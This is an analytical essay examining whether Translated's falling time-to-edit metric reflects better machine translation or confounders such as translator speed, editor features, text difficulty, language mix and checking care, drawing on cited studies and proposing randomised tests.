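The main public comparison of MT systems is the yearly competition at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). In 2025 the organisers used automatic scores to help choose which systems people would evaluate. For most language pairs in the human evaluation, professional annotators marked the errors in each translation, classed each one as minor or major, and gave the translation an overall score from 0 to 100. Annotators can therefore record a missing "not" as a major error, regardless of how long it takes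 to find.

Translated has also used human judgement to present its newer systems. To test Lara, Translated took 300 English sentences from real projects in tourism, finance and technology. Lara, Google Translate, DeepL and OpenAI's GPT-4o each translated them into nine languages, making 2,700 translations per system. Three professionals judged each translation without knowing which system had produced it or what the other two thought. A translation passed if at least two of them considered it suitable for professional use. Of Lara's translations, 65% passed, compared with between 54% and 58% for its competitors.

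The margin of error on Lara's score would be about two percentage points if the 2,700 results were independent, but it is somewhat wider because the same 300 sentences recur in every language. Lara's lead probably isn't due to chance, though Translated ran the test itself and chose both the sentences and the judges.

In the 2026 test of Lara 3, which used the same two-of-three rule, 82% of translations passed. The languages were different, so the rise from 65% doesn't measure Lara's improvement. It is also unclear how close 82% is to the practical maximum. Professionals often disagree about style, so some good human translations would presumably fail too.

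For its chart of progress towards "language singularity", Translated compared Lara with professionals of median ability and professionals from the top 1% of its network. All three translated chats, customer reviews and product descriptions, and the professionals worked without MT. Other professionals then marked grammatical mistakes, mistranslations and omissions without knowing who or what had produced each text. This tests whether MT matches human work more directly than measuring whether MT output takes one second per word to check.

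The chart includes a typical MT system, but its scale ends at 12 errors per 1,000 words. In 2022 Translated's figure for raw MT was about 50. MT may have improved a lot, but different texts or a narrower definition of an error could also explain much of the gap. Like TTE, EPT is only comparable over time if the texts and counting rules stay the same.

Blind tests remove several problems that affect the TTE trend. Every system translates the same sentences at the same time, so changes in the mix of work or in the editing tool can't favour one of them. Reviewers can't favour a familiar brand either. But a pass rate doesn't show how much work the failures need. A translation with one wrong term and one that needs redoing from scratch both count as failures, though the first might take five seconds to fix and the second two minutes. The judges also don't have to produce a version that a client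 will accept, which accounts for much of the cost.

Translated could combine the two methods by having Matecat randomly assign MT systems to documents during paid work, without telling translators which system they had. The company could then compare editing times under the same conditions and still know how much time each system saves.

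## What besides translation quality changes editing time?

TTE fell by about 1.5 seconds per word between 2015 and 2022. Editing time depends on who edits, what they translate, which tool they use and how the company pays them, so better MT, the obvious explanation for the drop, may not account for all of it. In its 2022 account, Translated named two influences besides MT quality, the editing tool and the quality of the finished translations, and called both negligible. In a later guide, it wrote only that a lower TTE "usually" indicates higher MT quality.

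### Faster translators

Editing time can vary far more between translators than between MT systems. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn divided the output of nine systems among nine translators so that each translator edited every text and worked with every system. The best system was trained on about 256 times as many sentences as the worst. Editing took an average of 4.06 seconds per word with the best system and 5.03 with the worst, a gap of about one second. The fastest translator averaged 2.86 seconds per word and the slowest 6.36, a gap of 3.5 seconds.

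Translated's average could therefore fall without any improvement in MT if faster translators did more of the work. If half the words go to translators who take 3 seconds per word and half to translators who take 5, the average is 4 seconds. If the faster group's share rises to 70%, the average falls to 3.6. Such a shift may have happened, because T-Rank considers on-time delivery when it picks translators, and that probably favours fast ones.

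Individual translators may also have sped up with practice. Post-editing was still a fairly new skill. None of the 15 post-editors in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* had ten years' experience of it, and eight had less than five. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn's two fastest translators had worked in translation for over ten years, but so had one of the slowest. The two fastest left the editing tool only three to five times per text, while the slowest left it more than 100 times, probably to look things up.

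Translated could control for changes in its workforce by comparing each translator's editing times with their own earlier times. That wouldn't control for practice, because translators gain experience while the MT improves. To control for practice, the company could compare people who were new to post-editing in 2015 with people who were new to it in 2022.

### A better editing tool

One of Translated's two reasons for ignoring changes in Matecat is that their effect is of a smaller order of magnitude than a typical TTE. But a tenth of a typical TTE is 0.2 to 0.35 seconds, which would be a small but not negligible share (13–23%) of the 1.5-second fall in TTE.

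The other, stronger reason is that the time needed for perfect translations has been stable, so Matecat can't have become much quicker to read or navigate. But this doesn't rule out an effect from features that make corrections quicker, such as replacing a term throughout a document. Those features save no time on perfect translations, but they could affect the published trend, which includes only sentences that translators corrected.

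Editor features can change editing time a lot. In *IntelliCAT* (2021), people translated short English documents into German in an editor with MT. Adding alternative suggestions, warnings about likely errors and links between matching words cut the average time per document from 688 to 556 seconds, or 19%. The documents had about 150 words each, so this saved about 0.9 seconds per word. Some of the saving may have come from formatting, since participants also had to restore bold type and footnotes.

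Layout also affects editing time. *The Impact of Text Presentation on Translator Performance* (Läubli, Simianer and colleagues, 2020) reports a controlled test in which professional translators copied text faster when the source sentence was above the translation instead of beside it. They also spotted errors within sentences faster when the tool split the text into sentences, but revised whole documents faster when it didn't.

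A new feature doesn't always help, though. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, studied editing by 42 professionals, with Translated recruiting those who worked into Italian. The main test had 24 of them correct MT from English into Italian or Dutch, with one of four kinds of highlighting:

- no highlights
- highlights where earlier editors had made changes
- highlights from a program trained on human error annotations
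- highlights where the MT system itself was uncertain

None of the four made translators consistently faster. Sarti and colleagues compared people's speeds with and without highlights. On biomedical texts, two-thirds were slower with highlights, some taking twice as long. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster with them, by up to three times. Translators' individual speed affected editing time more than the highlights did. A statistical model explained 93% of the variation in editing time when it included who was editing and which segment they were on, but only 41% when it didn't.

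Tools can also reduce recorded editing time without reducing the actual time spent. Kirchner (2020), in *Insights from Gathering MT Productivity Metrics at Scale*, analysed editing records from the computer company Dell and found 219 lightly edited segments with no recorded time. Translators had changed them with search and replace, which didn't start the timer. If Matecat also failed to time these edits, wider use of search and replace would lower TTE by more than the time it saved.

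Translated could measure the tool's effect by giving each new feature to a random half of its translators and comparing the two groups' editing times on the same MT engine. For past changes, it could look for sudden drops in TTE after each Matecat release among translators who hadn't changed engine.

### Easier texts

*Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023), the largest independent study of production data, shows how hard it is to separate the effect of MT from that of the texts it translates. The study used records from the company TranslateMedia covering 90 million words, 879 linguists and 11 language pairs. Linguists processed 66% more words per hour when post-editing than when translating from scratch, or 40% less time per word. The average change in speed ranged from a 130% gain for French to English to a 7% loss for English to Swedish.

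But TranslateMedia's managers chose which projects to send for post-editing, partly based on how well MT handled that kind of text. The post-edited texts were typically well structured and often repetitive, so they may have been easier to translate even without MT.

The next stage, revision, suggests that this matters. A second linguist revised every translation, to the same standard and for the same pay whether or not MT had produced the draft. Revisers were 38% faster with post-edited texts. Terribile suggests that these texts may have been easier, that post-editing may have produced better translations, or that revisers may have taken less care over them. In the extreme case, if easier texts explained the entire 38% and sped up the first stage just as much, MT itself would have made translators only about 20% faster (1.66 ÷ 1.38 = 1.20).

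Translated could test whether its texts are getting easier by having people translate a sample of incoming sentences from scratch every year. If they are, the time this takes would fall too. The texts may instead have become harder, because clients stopped paying people to check their easiest texts as MT improved. TTE would then understate the progress.

### A different mix of languages

Translated counts translations into only six languages, but editing speeds can differ greatly even among those. The table shows the range for the middle half of post-editing jobs in Terribile's data, converted from words per hour.

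| Language pair | Seconds per source word |
|---|---|
| English to French | 2.2–4.5 |
| English to Spanish | 2.4–5.5 |
| English to Italian | 2.5–7.2 |
| English to German | 2.7–7.5 |
| French to English | 3.1–4.9 |
| English to Portuguese | 4.8–9.2 |

The French and Portuguese ranges don't overlap. If French jobs averaged 3 seconds per word and Portuguese jobs 6, raising French from half to two-thirds of the words would cut the average from 4.5 to 4.0. Translated's filter doesn't restrict the source language, so a shift from Japanese–English to Spanish–English work could also lower the average.

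The texts and linguists in Terribile's data also differed between languages. In *DivEMT*, Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) removed the difference in texts by giving 18 professionals the same 112 short English documents to translate into Arabic, Dutch, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian or Vietnamese, three people per language. Each person translated some documents from scratch and, for the others, edited output from Google Translate or the open-source system mBART-50. With Google Translate, the median editing speed was equivalent to 2.1 seconds per word for Dutch and 4.9 for Ukrainian.

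With only three people per language, some of that gap may be between the people. Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects model, which estimates several influences on each time together:

log(seconds) = MT system + language + sentence length + translator + sentence + random error

The model also lets the effect of MT vary by language. Each translator worked both with and without MT, so differences in translators' speed don't distort the comparison. By this estimate, Google Translate cut editing time by about 59% for Italian, 39% for Ukrainian and 30% for Vietnamese.

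The language mix is the easiest of these influences for Translated to deal with. It could publish TTE for each language pair and combine the results with the same weights every year.

### Choosing an engine

Translators picked their own MT engine, which makes it hard to compare engines. Suppose two engines are equally good, but the fastest translators like trying new software and switch to the newer one. The newer engine's average TTE will be lower, even though nobody has become faster.

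This matters less for the overall trend, which includes everyone. Still, some of the fall in editing time could come from translators learning which engine suits which job, rather than from better engines. Translated could compare translators' editing times before and after they switched engines with the times of colleagues who hadn't switched yet.

There is better evidence that adaptive MT, the kind Translated's freelancers came to prefer, itself helps. *On the Evaluation of Adaptive Machine Translation for Human Post-Editing* (Bentivogli, Bertoldi and colleagues, 2016) compared it with a fixed system in a field test run by Fondazione Bruno Kessler. Sixteen professionals translated legal and IT texts from English into Italian or French. Using mixed-effects models to allow for differences between people and texts, the study found that adaptive MT reduced the share of text translators had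 to change by up to 10.6%. Human evaluators preferred its suggestions and found no significant difference between the finished translations.

That result measures edits, so the saving in seconds could be larger or smaller. Adaptive MT also makes it harder to say what counts as an improvement. If an engine retains a user's corrections, a long-standing user may get better drafts than a new customer with the same software. TTE would then fall as corrections accumulate, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

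### Pay and deadlines

Translated pays freelancers by the word, including for words that MT has already translated. At a fixed rate, someone who speeds up from 3.5 to 2 seconds per word earns 75% more per hour. *What the Harm?* (2024), an experiment on gender bias in MT that used Matecat, removed this incentive by paying most of the professionals for their time and keeping them in an online meeting for the full 50 minutes.

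However, pay or deadlines could explain a fall in editing time only if they changed too. For example, lower rates might force people to work faster to earn the same income. Translated could check this by comparing jobs with the same engine and similar texts but different rates or deadlines.

The required quality may also affect editing speed. At Dell, Kirchner found that translators worked faster when the content only had to be "good enough" than when it had to be of high quality. The "good enough" jobs were also larger, which makes it easier to get into a rhythm, so the lower standard may not fully explain the difference. Translated would need to show that its mix of quality requirements stayed the same.

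### Less careful checking

If translators began to trust MT more, they might read it less carefully, which would lower TTE but let more errors reach the client. Translated reports that the quality of delivered translations, measured in errors per thousand words (EPT), has not changed significantly.

That makes a collapse in quality unlikely, but it doesn't show that translators checked as carefully as before. Suppose raw MT improves from 80 errors per thousand words to 50, while the delivered text stays at 10. Translators caught 70 of 80 errors at first, or 88%, but only 40 of 50 later, or 80%. If they had still caught 88%, delivered errors would have fallen to about 6. So if quality holds steady while MT improves, translators may be checking less thoroughly, unless the remaining errors are harder to spot.

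The reply has two further problems. Translated included only jobs delivered at a high level of quality, so if it measured EPT on those jobs, that selection would itself keep the figure fairly stable. Translated also doesn't say whether it counted errors before or after a second professional reviewed the text. If it counted them afterward, a good reviewer could have hidden a decline in the first translator's work.

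The stable time for perfect translations is better evidence on this point than EPT. If people had started checking less carefully, they should have approved good sentences faster, and Translated reports that they didn't. But the company hasn't published the yearly times, and the set of sentences that count as perfect would have changed as the MT improved. In Kirchner's data, the unedited segments that people opened averaged only seven words, compared with 15 for all machine-translated segments. If longer sentences later joined the unedited group, the average time could stay level even if people were checking less carefully.

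Kirchner's data also show why unedited sentences are hard to time. In one year of English–German work, translators left 1,890 segments unedited, and the tool recorded no time for 1,389 of them. Kirchner concludes that translators approved these without looking at them. The other 501 took an average of 8 seconds, or about 1.1 seconds per word. This is close to Translated's one-second benchmark, so the benchmark is plausible for short sentences that someone checks. If the 1,389 untimed segments were as long as the others and counted as zero, the average would fall to 0.3 seconds per word.

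People's expectations of a text also affect how long they spend on it. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, post-editors spent 3.2 seconds per word on a human translation, while a separate group of reviewers spent 5.3 on the same unedited text. The reviewers had instructions to correct only real errors, so they should have had less to do. They may have taken longer because most of their other texts had already been post-edited and they didn't expect one that hadn't.

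Neither Sanchez-Torron and Koehn nor Sarti and colleagues in *QE4PE* found a clear link between a translator's speed and the quality of the result. *QE4PE* also offers a way to measure care directly. The researchers planted 13 serious errors in the machine output, such as reversed statements and altered numbers, and counted how many the translators corrected. Translators corrected 16–20% more of these errors when possible mistakes were highlighted. Translated could plant similar errors in test documents every year. If translators kept finding the same share in less time, reduced care would be unlikely to explain the faster editing.

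### Why 2 billion edits don't settle it

The measured fall in TTE has three parts:

measured fall = effect of better MT + effect of other changes + random error

More data reduces only the random error, which is already tiny. With a standard deviation of 2 seconds per word, 2 million independent segments give a standard error of 0.0014 seconds per word. The shift towards faster translators in the earlier example lowered the average by 0.4 seconds, nearly 300 times the standard error.

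Kirchner reports that average speed across nine languages rose from 1,050 to 1,300 words per hour (from 3.4 to 2.8 seconds per word) between January 2018 and November 2019, while Dell moved from statistical to neural MT. Translators also made fewer changes. Better MT probably explains much of this. But in Korean "good enough" content, speed dropped by 7% even though the amount of editing fell by 48%. Speeds also rose and fell from month to month, and Kirchner concludes that several factors affected them.

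Filtering out outliers can change the result even in a large sample. For English–Polish, post-editing was 18% faster than translating from scratch in Terribile's full data, but 4% slower after Terribile removed outliers, which were only 11% of the post-editing jobs. At least one outlier, at 9,721 words per hour, was clearly an error, but others could have been real. Adding more jobs of the same kind wouldn't show which average to believe.

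### Isolating MT quality

A randomised experiment can separate the effect of MT from the other influences on editing time. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) randomly gave 300 professional translators one of 13 language models or no AI help. They translated short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, and three other professionals graded the translations. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators took 12.3% less time and their grades rose by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. They are therefore unlikely to have saved time by working less carefully.

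This makes it very plausible that better MT caused much of the fall in TTE, but it doesn't show how much. The tasks took only about ten minutes each. Translators who had been slow on an initial task without AI saved 21.1% per tenfold increase, while fast ones saved 4.9%. Translated selects its freelancers for performance, so its gains might be closer to the lower figure.

For the blind, randomised test in Matecat suggested earlier, Translated could run an old engine and a new one on the same documents. For each sentence, half the translators would get the old engine's draft and half the new one's. Each translator would work with both engines but see each sentence only once. *CHORUS* (2026) used a similar approach to compare ways of working with AI, with 30 English–Chinese translators editing 20 sentences under each of two conditions.

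The tool, pay and deadlines would be the same for both engines, and the measured time would include time spent on sentences that translators left unchanged. Other professionals would then mark errors in the finished translations without knowing which engine produced the draft. If the new engine's drafts took less time to edit and the final error counts were no higher, better machine translation would be the only likely reason.

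Old engines may be hard to find, since companies such as Google update their systems without keeping earlier versions available. But Translated may still have the machine suggestions its translators edited in 2015. It could give those to today's translators alongside new machine translations of the same sentences, as long as the new engine hadn't trained on the corrected versions.

The test wouldn't need to be large. With a standard deviation of 2 seconds per word, 3,200 sentences per engine would measure the difference to within about 0.1 seconds per word. At 20 words per sentence and 2.5 seconds per word, editing the output of both engines would take about 90 hours.
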